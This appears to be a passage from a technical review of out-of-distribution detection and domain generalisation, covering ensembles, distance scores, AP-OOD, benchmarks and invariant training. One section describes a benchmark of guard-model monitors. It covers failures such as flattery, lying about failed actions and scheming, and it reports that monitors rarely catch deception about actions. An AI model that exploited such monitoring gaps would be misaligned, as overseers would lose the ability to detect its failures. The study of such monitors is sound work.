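An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task, for example with different random seeds. Their predictions should match where the training data determine the answer, and may differ elsewhere. The tutorial *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends model uncertainty as the leading approach to OOD detection, because it should be low within the training data and high outside them.

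For a classifier, one measure of disagreement is:

s(x) = H(average of the members' probabilities) − average of H(each member's probabilities)

Here H is entropy, which is highest when a model spreads its probability evenly. Suppose every member gives a forum post a 50% chance of coming from an extravert. The average is also 50%, so its entropy and each member's entropy are 1 bit, and the disagreement is zero. Now suppose half the members give a 100% chance and the other half give 0%. The average is still 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each member's entropy is zero, so the disagreement is 1 bit. The highest average probability is 50% in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

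An ensemble can distinguish a text that is familiar but ambiguous from one for which the training data don't determine a prediction. But developers have to train several models and run them all on every input.

Disagreement among an ensemble's members is good evidence that an input is unfamiliar. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the input is familiar, because the method fails when all the members make the same mistake. For example, straight lines fitted to plenty of data from the curve y = x² between x = 0 and x = 1 will all be wrong by about the same amount at x = 2. Members will also agree if they rely on the same shortcut feature or all drift towards the same constant answer.

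### Training with example outliers

Developers can also collect examples of unfamiliar inputs and train the model to treat them differently. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes one such method, outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to give every class the same probability on these examples. With ten classes, the target is 10% each.

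Liu, Owens and colleagues instead trained the classifier to separate the two groups by energy. They added this penalty to the usual loss:

max(0, E(x_in) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x_out))²

Here x_in is a familiar example and x_out an outlier. The penalty is zero if familiar examples have an energy below m_in and outliers have an energy above m_out. If m_in is −20 and m_out is −5, a familiar example with an energy of −12 adds 8² = 64 to the penalty, and an outlier with the same energy adds 7² = 49. This training fixes the overall level of the logits, which the ordinary loss does not determine.

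The outliers came from a huge collection of web images. Using them reduced the object classifier's average FPR95 to 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for outlier exposure and 33% for energy without outliers.

Such results depend on whether the outliers resemble what the system will later receive. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* describes a simple variant in which developers train an extra output to be high on outliers and low on familiar inputs. It warns that such a detector will probably do very well on outliers from the collection it trained on but fail on different ones. For example, a personality model's detector trained with computer code and recipes as outliers might flag more code but still accept cover letters. Li, Lu and colleagues found that outlier exposure can also reduce accuracy on familiar classes whose appearance has changed.

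### From many tokens to one score

Applying a distance method to text requires an extra step. A language model computes a separate representation for every token, so a cover letter may have hundreds, and the detector has to combine them.

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, studied a model that summarised BBC news articles. They averaged the token representations within each training article, fitted a single Gaussian distribution to these averages, and calculated each new article's Mahalanobis distance from that distribution. The method doesn't need classes because it measures distance from a single mean, μ.

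On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, this gave an AUROC of only 65%. The researchers improved it by subtracting a second distance:

relative distance = distance to the BBC articles − distance to general web text

An article can be far from the average BBC article because it is unusual in ways that many texts are. Relative distance accounts for this by taking the distance to BBC articles minus the distance to web text. If these distances are 900 and 950, the relative distance is −50, and the article is more typical of the BBC than of the web. If they are 900 and 700, it is 200, which suggests that the article is unfamiliar. Using relative distance raised the AUROC on CNN and Daily Mail articles to 83%. A classifier trained to separate BBC articles from web text reached 99.7%, but relative distance was better at placing other news articles between BBC news and more distant texts such as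 Reddit stories.

Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the model's output is under its own probabilities, was worse than guessing at detecting that the CNN and Daily Mail articles were unfamiliar, with an AUROC of 42%. A bad summary can be very predictable, such as the stock sentence "All images are copyrighted", which the model often produced when given CNN articles.

The same methods worked less well with a translation model. None of them reliably identified legal texts as unfamiliar, and the relative distance had an AUROC of 39% on the input sentences. This may be partly because legal texts shared more individual words with the training data than any other test set did.

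### AP-OOD

Averaging can remove the information a detector needs. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) replaces the plain average with a weighted one and learns the weights from familiar text.

Their illustration uses texts of two tokens, each represented by two numbers. Familiar texts contain one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1). Unfamiliar texts contain one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds have an average of about (0, 0), so no method that starts from the average can distinguish them.

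AP-OOD learns a direction w and gives each token z a weight proportional to exp(β z·w), where β controls how strongly the weights favour tokens that point along w. Suppose w is (1, 1) and β is 1. In a familiar text, z·w is 2 for one token and −2 for the other, so the weights are about 0.98 and 0.02, and the product of the weighted average token with w is about 1.93. In an unfamiliar text, z·w is 0 for both tokens, so the weights are equal and the product is 0.

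The detector calculates the same quantity for all the tokens in the training texts together, which here also gives 1.93. The squared difference is therefore 0 for the familiar text and about 3.7 for the unfamiliar one. The full method adds up these squared differences over many learned directions:

d² = Σ (w·z̄ − w·μ)²

Here z̄ is the weighted average for the new text, and μ is the weighted average for the training texts. Each direction w has its own z̄ and μ. When β is zero, all tokens have equal weight, and the formula becomes the Mahalanobis distance if there are as many directions as features.

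The detector learns directions w in which familiar texts differ little from the overall reference. Shrinking every w to zero would achieve this trivially, so the loss includes a term that penalises small values of w. Training does not change the language model. If developers have example outliers, they can also train the detector to give these a large distance. In the tests, using more outliers improved detection more.

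On the summarisation model, AP-OOD cut the average FPR95 from 27.77% for the best earlier method to 5.91%. The reduction was smaller on an English-to-French translation model, from 75.19% to 68.13%. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar sentences, the translation system would still accept more than two thirds of unfamiliar ones.

Another version of the paper, with slightly different averages, gives the results for each test set. In summarisation, most of the gain came from other news articles, those from CNN and the Daily Mail, where FPR95 fell from 74% to 13%. Earlier methods already detected Reddit stories and chat dialogues almost perfectly. In translation, the detector wrongly accepted 22–26% of sentences about information technology, depending on whether it used input or output representations. On one set of news sentences it accepted 94–95%, which is no better than random scores.

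The length of the texts may explain part of the contrast, since the summariser received whole articles and the translator single sentences. Ren and colleagues noted that their translation datasets differed less from one another for this reason. A personality model that reads a full cover letter is closer to the summariser in this respect, but it would not necessarily have an FPR95 of 6%.

In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2024) compared common detectors on LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters and found that a simple score based on the angle between representations worked best. They attribute this to the models' representations pointing more evenly in all directions than those of smaller models such as BERT. A more basic difficulty, according to Hofmann and colleagues, is that it is unclear which distribution a detector should compare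 an input with, because the training data of large models are often secret and extremely broad, and training has several stages.

### An attempt to explain the flag

A user cannot tell from a distance of 3.7 what is unusual about an input. Karmacharya and colleagues tried to make the score easier to interpret with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts a representation into a longer list of features and can reconstruct the original from that list. Nearly all the features are zero for any one input, and ideally each corresponds to one recognisable concept.

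Their detector, SAID, works on a finished image classifier:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on each of several layers, using the classifier's training images.
2. Calculate the average feature list for each class at each layer.
3. For a new image, let the classifier predict a class, then measure the cosine similarity between the image's features and that class's average. Cosine similarity is 1 if two lists have the same pattern and 0 if they have no active features in common.
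4. Average the similarities over the layers and flag the image if the result is below a threshold.

Suppose the average image of a dog has the values 0.8 for fur, 0.6 for a snout and 0 for metal. An image with 0.8 for fur, 0 for a snout and 0.6 for metal has a similarity of 0.64 to that average. If the classifier predicts "dog", the missing snout and the unexpected metal may explain the low score.

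The researchers labelled each feature by giving GPT-5.5 the training images that activated it most strongly and asking for a short description. The prompt included sample answers such as "white and brown dogs" and "spiders on a spider web". They then used GPT-5.5 to judge whether the strongest features in 400 test images matched what the images showed. The features matched familiar images better than unfamiliar ones, especially in the later layers.

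SAID also detected images of new classes well. With a vision transformer, its average AUROC was 92.4%, compared with 89.4% for the best of seven other methods. With an older type of network, its AUROC lead was only 0.3 percentage points, and another method had a slightly lower FPR95. Using several layers helped on every dataset, because blur and noise were easiest to detect in the earlier layers and some unfamiliar objects in the last.

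The explanations are less well tested than the detection. The same model wrote the labels and judged them. A mismatched label also doesn't prove that its feature caused the flag, since the score depends on hundreds of active features at several layers. Karmacharya and colleagues describe the differences between layers as a diagnostic aid, not as evidence of a cause. They tested only images, so it isn't known whether the method could show, for example, that a cover letter lacks the features of an argument between forum members.

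### When the output is a number

A model that predicts a trait score has no class probabilities or logits, so the confidence and energy methods can't be used. The predicted score can't replace them, because if the model predicts close to the average training score on unfamiliar texts, its output will look ordinary. The other methods still work, some with small changes.

| Method | When the output is a class | When the output is a number |
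|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | One minus the top class probability | Unavailable |
| Energy | −log Σ exp(logit) | Unavailable |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance to the nearest class average | Distance to the average of all training inputs |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the k-th nearest training input | The same |
| Input likelihood | −log p(x) | The same |
| Ensemble | Disagreement between class probabilities | Standard deviation of the predictions |
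| Training with outliers | Even probabilities or high energy on outliers | An extra output that recognises outliers |

For an ensemble, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* recommends using the standard deviation of the models' predictions. If five models give a forum post extraversion scores of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, the standard deviation is 0.06. If they give a cover letter −0.5, 0.4, 1.0, 1.6 and 2.5, the average is still 1.0 but the standard deviation is 1.02. A single network can also estimate its own variance. However, if that estimate drifts towards the constant that best fits the training data, as Kang and colleagues observed, it will be about as large as the overall variance of the training scores. Familiar inputs that are very hard to predict could get the same estimate.

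Most detection research uses classifiers, but *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025) also tests its detector on three datasets with numerical answers, including house prices and wine quality. The detector works directly on the input features, without a network to represent them. One dataset required the detector to check features jointly. Checking each feature separately can miss a strange combination, such as an adult who is 190 cm tall and weighs 45 kg, when neither value is very rare by itself. The researchers created the unfamiliar inputs by splitting each dataset at a certain value of the answer, which is convenient for testing but quite different from a change in the type of input.

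Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Residual Dynamics Augmented Predictive Control for Indirect Drone-Ball Manipulation*, provide a simple example of the whole procedure. A drone tilts a beam to guide a rolling ball, and a small neural network predicts a correction to the ball's acceleration. The network has five inputs, such as the ball's position and the angle of the beam. The researchers put all five on a common scale by subtracting each one's training average and dividing by its standard deviation. The score is the distance to the nearest training example:

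d(z) = min ‖z − zᵢ‖, over all training examples zᵢ.

The threshold was 0.564, the 99th percentile of the distances in six held-out runs. A threshold based on a few runs is imprecise, and in six further runs an average of 2.6% of the inputs exceeded this one, instead of the intended 1%. When the network helped to control the drone, the share rose to 15% in runs with a fixed target and 18% in runs with a moving one, with large differences between runs.

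The controller performed badly with this network, and the researchers wanted to know whether unfamiliar inputs were the cause. Tracking errors did not consistently rise with the share of inputs whose unfamiliarity score exceeded the threshold, and some runs with large errors had no such inputs. The score therefore did not reliably predict how well the system would perform.

The nearest-neighbour score also missed part of the shift. In the runs with a fixed target, the ball spent much more of its time on certain parts of the beam than it had in the training data. Most inputs were still close to a training example, so their scores stayed below the threshold. A detector that scores one input at a time can't detect a change in how often familiar inputs occur. That requires comparing a batch of inputs with the training data.

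## How reliable is out-of-distribution detection?

Detectors often recognise inputs that differ greatly from the training data but miss those that differ only slightly. No method is best on every test, and results can also depend on incidental details, such as the colour of an ink mark or the length of a text. If unfamiliar inputs are rare, even a detector with a good score will produce mostly false alarms.

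### When most flags are false alarms

Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are OOD, and its detector has an FPR95 of 30%, meaning that it wrongly accepts 30% of OOD inputs when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. The detector flags 70 of the 100 OOD inputs, but it also flags 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. Only 70 of the 565 flags, or about 12%, are correct.

A better score would hardly help at this threshold. Even if the detector caught all 100 unfamiliar inputs, only 17% of its flags would be correct, because the 495 false alarms would remain. For half its flags to be correct, a detector that catches 70 unfamiliar inputs could flag at most 70 familiar ones, a false-alarm rate of 0.7%.

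The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common unfamiliar inputs are. If they made up 10% of the total, the same detector would flag 450 familiar inputs and 700 unfamiliar ones, so 61% of its flags would be correct. A flag is therefore much more trustworthy when a company starts sending its forum model many cover letters than when it sends one only occasionally.

Some researchers define FPR95 differently. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the share of familiar inputs that a detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. With 9,900 familiar inputs and 100 unfamiliar ones, a value of 30% would mean 2,970 false alarms and 95 correct flags, so only about 3% of flags would be correct.

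### Tests on images

OpenOOD v1.5 is a standard set of tests for detectors of unfamiliar images, built to correct mistakes in earlier comparisons. Some researchers had tuned their detectors on the same unfamiliar images they used for the final test. In the first version of OpenOOD, some classes of outliers used for training also appeared in the test, so detectors only had to recognise classes they had been trained on. The new version keeps the outlier classes for training and testing separate.

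Zhang and colleagues compared nearly 40 methods on ImageNet, and none was best on every dataset. Detectors did much better on the "far" test sets than on the "near" ones, partly because the researchers had sorted the test sets by how well detectors did on them. They sorted them this way because ImageNet has so many classes that they couldn't easily judge which new classes were similar to existing ones.

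They also ran a harder test, called full-spectrum detection, which adds images of known classes in a new form, such as a blurred photograph or a painting of a dog. The detector should accept these and flag only new classes. All the methods struggled.

Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, tested the opposite ability, noticing that familiar classes have changed in appearance. They applied 14 common detectors to a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. The table shows the lowest and highest AUROC among them, and the result for DisCoPatch, a detector trained on labelled examples of both original and changed images.

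| Changed images | Lowest of 14 | Highest of 14 | DisCoPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs, collected in the same way as the originals | 54% | 59% | 91% |
| AI-generated pictures | 50% | 61% | 93% |
| Photographs with noise, blur or other corruption | 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Paintings, sketches and other renderings | 64% | 87% | 72% |

On the two collections closest to the training data, most of the 14 detectors scored between 54% and 59%, not much better than guessing. On the paintings and sketches, the best three reached 85–87%. DisCoPatch's results show that the new photographs and AI-generated pictures differ detectably from the originals, but the ordinary detectors make little use of these differences. One reason may be that they rely mostly on the network's last layers. Gabetni and colleagues found that the middle layers separated changed images from the originals best, while the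 last layers, which specialise in telling classes apart, had lost some of this information.

OpenOOD's full-spectrum tests also include three of these four collections but treat them as familiar. Flagging a sketch of a dog, which is correct in the table's comparison, would therefore be a mistake in those tests. A low score in the table is a fault only if the user wants to know about changes in appearance.

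### When conditions change for everything

Fog affects everything a car's camera records, including objects that the car's model was not trained on. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) imitated such changes by applying 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and snow, to both familiar and unfamiliar images. The detectors still had to find the images of new classes. The table gives the average AUROC for some of the detectors, with ImageNet as the familiar data.

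| Detector | Uses statistics from the training data? | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | No | 87% | 73% |
| Energy | No | 86% | 76% |
| Nearest neighbours | Yes | 76% | 38% |
| Mahalanobis distance, one layer | Yes | 81% | 26% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | Yes | 91% | 51% |
| DART | No | 96% | 89% |

The relative Mahalanobis distance was the best of the earlier methods on clean images but fell to chance on corrupted ones. Some others fell far below chance, usually ranking a corrupted familiar image as stranger than a corrupted unfamiliar one. These methods compare each input with clean training images, and that comparison becomes misleading when every input is corrupted. But when the familiar data was a collection of smaller photographs, most detectors that used training statistics scored 59–68% on corrupted images, about the same as those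 that didn't.

DART, the researchers' own method, avoids fixed training statistics. It uses class probabilities to divide the first batch of images into probably familiar and probably unfamiliar groups, and averages the representations in each. It scores later images by which average they are closer to, and updates both averages as conditions change. The main tests suited this approach, because half of every batch was unfamiliar and all the unfamiliar images came from one collection. When the researchers mixed unfamiliar images from five collections, DART's AUROC fell to 68%.

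### The Invisible Gorilla Effect

Detectors tend to find an unfamiliar object more easily if it resembles the part of the image that the model uses for its task, as with red ink marks near reddish skin lesions. Anthony and colleagues named this the Invisible Gorilla Effect, after a psychology experiment in which people counted basketball passes between players in white shirts and many failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit walking through the game.

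The study tested 40 detection methods on seven benchmarks, with almost 3,800 combinations of settings. On real photographs of skin, methods based on internal representations had an AUROC 7.1 percentage points lower, on average, when the unfamiliar object's colour was unlike the lesions. The average drop was only 1.5 points for methods that use the model's output or its last layer before the output, but those methods had lower scores to begin with. None of them reached an AUROC of 77% on colour charts (printed cards that photographers place beside the skin), even when the colours resembled the lesions, while the best representation-based method reached 97%.

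Other differences between the photographs containing each colour could have caused the effect, so the researchers recoloured the charts digitally. Most methods still did worse on the dissimilar colours. The researchers also varied the feature that the classifiers had to learn. An enlarged heart normally appears bright on a chest X-ray, so they trained some classifiers on ordinary X-rays and others on copies with darkened hearts. They then added small squares of varying brightness as the unfamiliar objects. The Mahalanobis detector did about 6% better on the brightest squares than on the darkest when the training images had bright hearts, and about 4% better on the darkest when they had dark hearts.

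The missed objects were not harmless. Purple ink lowered the skin classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points and black ink by 9.

A likely cause is that differences in colour lie mostly along directions in which the training representations vary widely, and the Mahalanobis distance gives such directions little weight. Ignoring the five directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap for several methods. These directions were identified using colour charts and the correction was tested on ink, so it worked on a different kind of object. Randomly changing the colours of training images was less reliable, and strong changes reduced ordinary accuracy by 5.5 points.

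### Detectors that measure the length of a text

A detector for text can appear to recognise unfamiliar content when it is responding to length. A language model divides its attention among all the tokens in a text, and the entropy of a division among T tokens can be as high as log T. Longer texts therefore tend to have higher attention entropy, whatever they are about. *How Language Models Process Out-of-Distribution Inputs* reports that the scores of several recent detectors correlated strongly with length, and that the detectors' performance fell to near chance on texts of matched length. Likelihood has a similar weakness, because language models tend to give shorter sentences a higher likelihood regardless of their meaning (*Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, 2024).

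*Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) reports more mixed results from tests of four scores on a small language model. Saghir sorted normal and unusual texts into groups of similar length, then drew equal numbers of both from each group. The table shows AUROC before and after this matching for spam messages and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety rules.

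| Score | Spam, all | Spam, matched | Jailbreaks, all | Jailbreaks, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-D²H | 91.9% | 53.0% | 83.6% | 45.5% |
| CED-1C | 89.0% | 82.8% | 83.9% | 62.6% |
| Input-TV | 52.8% | 80.5% | 30.0% | 53.3% |
| Trajectory radius | 82.8% | 84.8% | 76.5% | 85.0% |

After matching, Input-D²H, which depends on how token representations spread out and drift between layers, lost all its apparent success. CED-1C kept most of its success on spam, and the other two scores improved. So matching doesn't always lower a score, but it can change which method looks best. The matched results also describe a different population of texts. For the trajectory radius, only 30% of the spam test texts remained, because many lengths occurred mostly in one group.

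Matching text lengths also exposed a problem with the trajectory radius, which measures how far a text is from normal texts in how its representation changes from layer to layer. On hate speech, its AUROC was 44%, worse than chance, although a simple classifier trained with labels on the same features reached 64%. The features therefore contained useful information, but the distance tended to rank texts in the wrong order.

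This can happen because a group's average squared distance from a reference point is the squared distance of the group's centre plus the group's spread. Suppose normal texts are centred on the reference point with a spread of 10, so their average is 10. If hateful texts have a centre 1 unit away but a spread of only 5, their average is 1 + 5 = 6. Most of the hateful texts then look more normal than the normal texts, even though the two groups differ. Making the spreads equal raised the AUROC on hate speech to 55% but lowered it on spam from 74% to 64%, so it isn't a general solution.

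A detector for the Swedish personality model could fail in a similar way. The students rated extracts of at most 160 words, and many cover letters are longer. To test whether the detector relies on length, a developer could cut the letters and the forum posts to the same number of words.

### Detecting unforeseen failures of AI systems

Companies often use classifiers called guard models to check an AI system's conversations for unsafe behaviour. A guard model can miss a kind of failure that was absent from its training data. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) introduced a benchmark called MOOD to test whether OOD detection can help catch such failures. They trained their own guard models on a limited dataset that left out seven kinds of failure, including extreme flattery, lying about failed actions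 and scheming. Training their own models meant they didn't have to guess what commercial guard models had been trained on.

At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations, the guard model alone caught an average of 38.8% of the unforeseen failures. Combining it with a Mahalanobis distance detector and a perplexity detector raised this to 45.7%. An ensemble of five guard models did slightly worse than one, because the five models' outputs were nearly the same. In another family of models, the best combination built on a small model did at least as well as a guard model 20 times larger.

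Results varied widely around the average. The two detectors raised the share of jailbreaks caught from 46% to 70%, but no method caught even 20% of the cases of deception about actions or of insecure computer code. Perplexity is an average over the whole conversation, so a few unusual tokens in a long exchange barely change it.

False alarms were also much more common than expected from the 1% threshold. When the researchers translated harmless conversations into Swahili, the guard model flagged none of them, but adding the Mahalanobis detector caused it to flag 98%. The detector correctly identified the conversations as unfamiliar, but they were safe. Adding just 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's training data cut the false alarms to 8% without reducing the average share of failures caught. This correction needs little data, but someone must first notice the false alarms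 and check that the conversations are safe.

### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues, whose classifier represented dogs much like cats, argue that such failures all occur because neither confidence scores nor distance scores directly measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. A confidence score measures a classifier's uncertainty among the known classes, and a distance score measures how unusual an input's representation is.

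Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so low confidence in any one label is reasonable even though the photograph is familiar. Confidence-based detectors distinguished such photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. Across 14 image models, detectors based on the model's output wrongly accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

For distance scores, the researchers estimated the best result that the representations allow by training a simple classifier on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which no real detector would have. Even with a very large model's representations, the classifier's AUROC on a difficult set of new classes was more than 5 points below perfect. Real detectors did considerably worse, largely because they gave weight to many irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful features raised the Mahalanobis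 detector's AUROC by over 10 points on average. But the best features for detecting one collection of images made detection worse on others, so a developer can't choose them without knowing which unfamiliar images the model will receive.

The objection also applies to ensembles, although *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* recommends model uncertainty as the leading approach. Li and colleagues point out that unlimited familiar data would eliminate uncertainty about the model's parameters, but unfamiliar inputs would still exist. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, add that disagreement among M equally weighted models can't exceed log M, which is 2.32 bits for five models. Once five models disagree completely, a stranger input can't get a higher score.

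Aldomà and colleagues trained five classifiers on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on a mixture in which a fifth of the images were house numbers. The house numbers were concentrated among the most uncertain predictions, but many familiar photographs were also in that group. The models did not consistently disagree more about the house numbers than about the familiar photographs.

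The two papers largely agree on the problem but not on the remedy. Aldomà and colleagues want systems to model both the probability of the input, p(x), and the probability of each answer given that input, p(y|x). A system could then assess whether an input belongs to its domain separately from its confidence in the answer. Li and colleagues had already argued that p(x) is also the wrong quantity for this purpose, and gave an example in which a worse model of the familiar data is a better detector.

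Suppose familiar inputs are numbers from a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones come from a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A correct model of the familiar inputs gives the highest density to numbers near 0, so −2 and 2 count as equally unfamiliar. Its AUROC is about 86%. A model that wrongly places the centre far below 0 has an AUROC of about 92%, because it gives lower density to higher numbers and the unfamiliar inputs happen to be higher. If they were centred on −2 instead, the wrong model would do very badly and the correct one would do as well as before. A density model can therefore be a reasonable choice when nothing is known about the unfamiliar inputs, but it can't be the best detector for every kind.

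### What no detector can learn

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues proved that no algorithm can reliably learn to detect unfamiliar inputs if those inputs may come from any distribution at all. They also noted that the assumptions behind their impossibility results don't always hold in practice, and derived conditions under which detection can be learned.

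Some restriction on the distribution of unfamiliar inputs is necessary. A finite sample never includes everything that its source can produce, so a useful detector must accept some inputs that were not in the sample. If unfamiliar inputs can follow any distribution, they might all be among the inputs that the detector accepts, and it would miss every one.

Overlap between the distributions sets another limit, even for a detector that knows both of them exactly. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs are equally common, Gabetni and colleagues note, the lowest possible error rate is:

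½ (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of inputs. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never produce the same input. Suppose "I am a reliable person" makes up 30% of one-sentence cover letters and 10% of one-sentence forum posts, and the only other sentence is "I work hard". TV is then 0.2, and even the best detector is wrong 40% of the time. Longer texts usually offer more evidence, so this limit matters most for short inputs and small shifts.

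### Detecting harm instead of unfamiliarity

A detector may not need to recognise every unfamiliar input. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guerin, Delmas and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a detector by whether it discards incorrect predictions. By this standard, if a film-review classifier also works on Yelp reviews, the detector doesn't need to reject them.

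Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, propose a score that responds to a shift only if the model's output is sensitive to it. Write f(x) for the output and p(x) for the density of the training inputs. The score is:

s(x) = Δf(x) + ∇log p(x) · ∇f(x)

The gradient ∇f lists how fast the output changes with each input feature, ∇log p points towards where training inputs become denser, and Δf measures how the output curves. Under mild conditions, the average score on the training distribution is zero. On a new distribution q, the average becomes:

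−average of ∇f(x) · ∇log(q(x)/p(x))

The score measures how far the inputs have shifted in directions that change the output. Suppose a model predicts x₂ − x₁ from two independent features, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The score is then x₁ − x₂. If both features rise by 7, the average score and the model's average output both stay at 0. If x₁ rises by 7 and x₂ falls by 7, the average score is 14. The inputs move equally far in both cases, so a density-based detector would treat the two shifts alike. In an experiment of this kind with a small neural network, prediction errors and the size of the score were both largest for shifts in the direction to which the task was most sensitive.

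The score also worked as intended on handwritten digits. Moving the digits around the picture hardly affected the classifier's accuracy or the score, while rotating them lowered accuracy and raised the score.

Results on standard benchmarks were less clear. With small photographs as the familiar data, TASTE had the best overall AUROC of ten methods, but it scored only 63%, against 61% for the runner-up. On ImageNet, an extended version had the best overall average, 80%, but two-thirds of that average comes from adversarial images, which are altered to mislead the model. On ordinary unfamiliar images, the extended version scored 85%, while the best competitor reached 94%.

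TASTE also depends on a good estimate of ∇log p, and Kozyra and Reinert offer no simple way to check whether an estimate is good enough. A more basic problem is that TASTE measures a model's sensitivity, which can differ from its error. If a classifier ignores the features that distinguish dogs from cats, its output doesn't change with them, so TASTE can't respond to them. Like any score that uses only the inputs and the model, it also can't detect concept shift.

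## Which training and adaptation methods reduce the loss of accuracy?

No known method reliably reduces the loss of accuracy on every task, and well-tuned ordinary training on all the available data is hard to beat. Other methods can help when their assumptions hold, and developers choose among them based on what they know about the new domain.

| What developers have from the new domain | Method | What has to be true |
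|---|---|---|
| Nothing, but several training domains | Robust or invariant training | The new domain is related to the training domains in a particular way |
| Nothing, but a pretrained model | Careful fine-tuning | The pretrained representation already suits the new domain |
| Unlabelled inputs | Importance weighting | The training data include every kind of input, and p(y\|x) has not changed |
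| Inputs that arrive during use | Test-time adaptation | The model's answers are mostly right already |
| The average and spread of the correct scores | Rescaling the predictions | The model ranks people well |
| Labelled examples | Recalibration or retraining | The examples are representative |

### Training for the worst domain

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the examples from all training domains and minimises the average error. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives a toy case where this works poorly. One rule has an error rate of 30% in every domain, while another has an error rate of 0% in half the domains and 50% in the rest. Ordinary training picks the second rule because its average error is 25%, even though that rule may be useless in a new domain.

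Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) would pick the first rule, because it minimises the error in the worst training domain:

minimise over f: max R_e(f), where R_e(f) is the average loss of model f in domain e.

One method gives more weight during training to the domains that currently have the largest errors. If a new domain is a mixture of the training domains, its error can't exceed that of the worst training domain. A new forum might be close to a mixture of the forums used in training, but a set of cover letters is not.

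The method can also waste training on a domain with unreliable labels. If one forum's ratings were mostly noise, its error would stay high whatever the model learned, and training would keep concentrating on it. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a partial remedy in which a baseline, such as the variance of the domain's labels, is subtracted from each domain's error.

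### Looking for a relation that holds everywhere

Arjovsky and colleagues also constructed a case in which both ordinary training and group DRO fail. The model has to predict y from two features. The first, x₁, follows a bell curve with variance σ². y is x₁ plus noise, also with variance σ², and the second feature, x₂, is y plus noise with variance 1. The two training domains have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20.

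Because x₂ is a close copy of y, ordinary training relies on it. The best linear rule for the pooled data is about 0.06x₁ + 0.94x₂, with an average squared error of 0.94. But x₂ is a consequence of y, and the relationship between them may be different in a new domain. If x₂ were stuck at 1,000,000, this rule would predict about 940,000 every time, while the rule "y = x₁" would be unaffected.

Group DRO doesn't find that rule either, because its solution is also a solution to ordinary training under some weighting of the domains. For these two domains, every weighting gives x₂ a coefficient between 0.91 and 0.95.

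Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation of the inputs from which one and the same predictor is best in every training domain. Only x₁ qualifies here, since the best coefficient for x₁ alone is 1 in both domains, while the best coefficients for x₂ vary. Searching for such a representation directly is very hard, so the practical version adds a penalty to the usual loss:

Σ [R_e(f) + λ · (slope of R_e(w·f) at w = 1)²], summed over the training domains.

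The slope shows whether multiplying all the predictions by a number w slightly different from 1 would lower the error in that domain. For the pooled rule, the slopes are about 0.59 and −0.59, because its predictions are slightly too large in the first domain and slightly too small in the second. For "y = x₁", both slopes are zero. However, that rule's errors in the two domains add up to 30, against 1.9 for the pooled rule, so the penalty favours "y = x₁" only if λ exceeds about 41. If the new domain is like the old ones, ignoring x₂ makes the error much larger.

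IRM assumes that some features have the same relation to the answer in all domains, including the new one, and that the training domains differ enough to reveal which features don't. The second assumption is demanding, as Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) showed in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. Even with unlimited data from each domain, in the linear case of the classification problem they analysed, IRM finds the right rule only if there are more training domains than dimensions of domain-dependent features. The Swedish personality model had texts from four websites, which would be enough for at most three such dimensions, and text probably has far more.

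The guarantee is weaker still for non-linear models. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that such a model can nearly satisfy the IRM objective and match the ideal rule almost perfectly in the training domains, yet behave like an ordinarily trained model in a sufficiently different domain. If the unstable features' relation to the answer is reversed in that domain, the model's accuracy is close to zero.

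### Do specialised methods beat ordinary training?

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a testbed called DomainBed to compare eight specialised methods with ordinary training under equal conditions. They trained 45,900 networks on seven image datasets, holding out each domain in turn. The table shows the average accuracy of some of the methods and, separately, their accuracy on Colored MNIST, a set of digits whose colour is related to the label differently in each domain. The CORAL method matches the average and covariance of the internal features across domains. "Tuned on training domains" means the researchers chose settings without using the test domain, as a real developer would have to.

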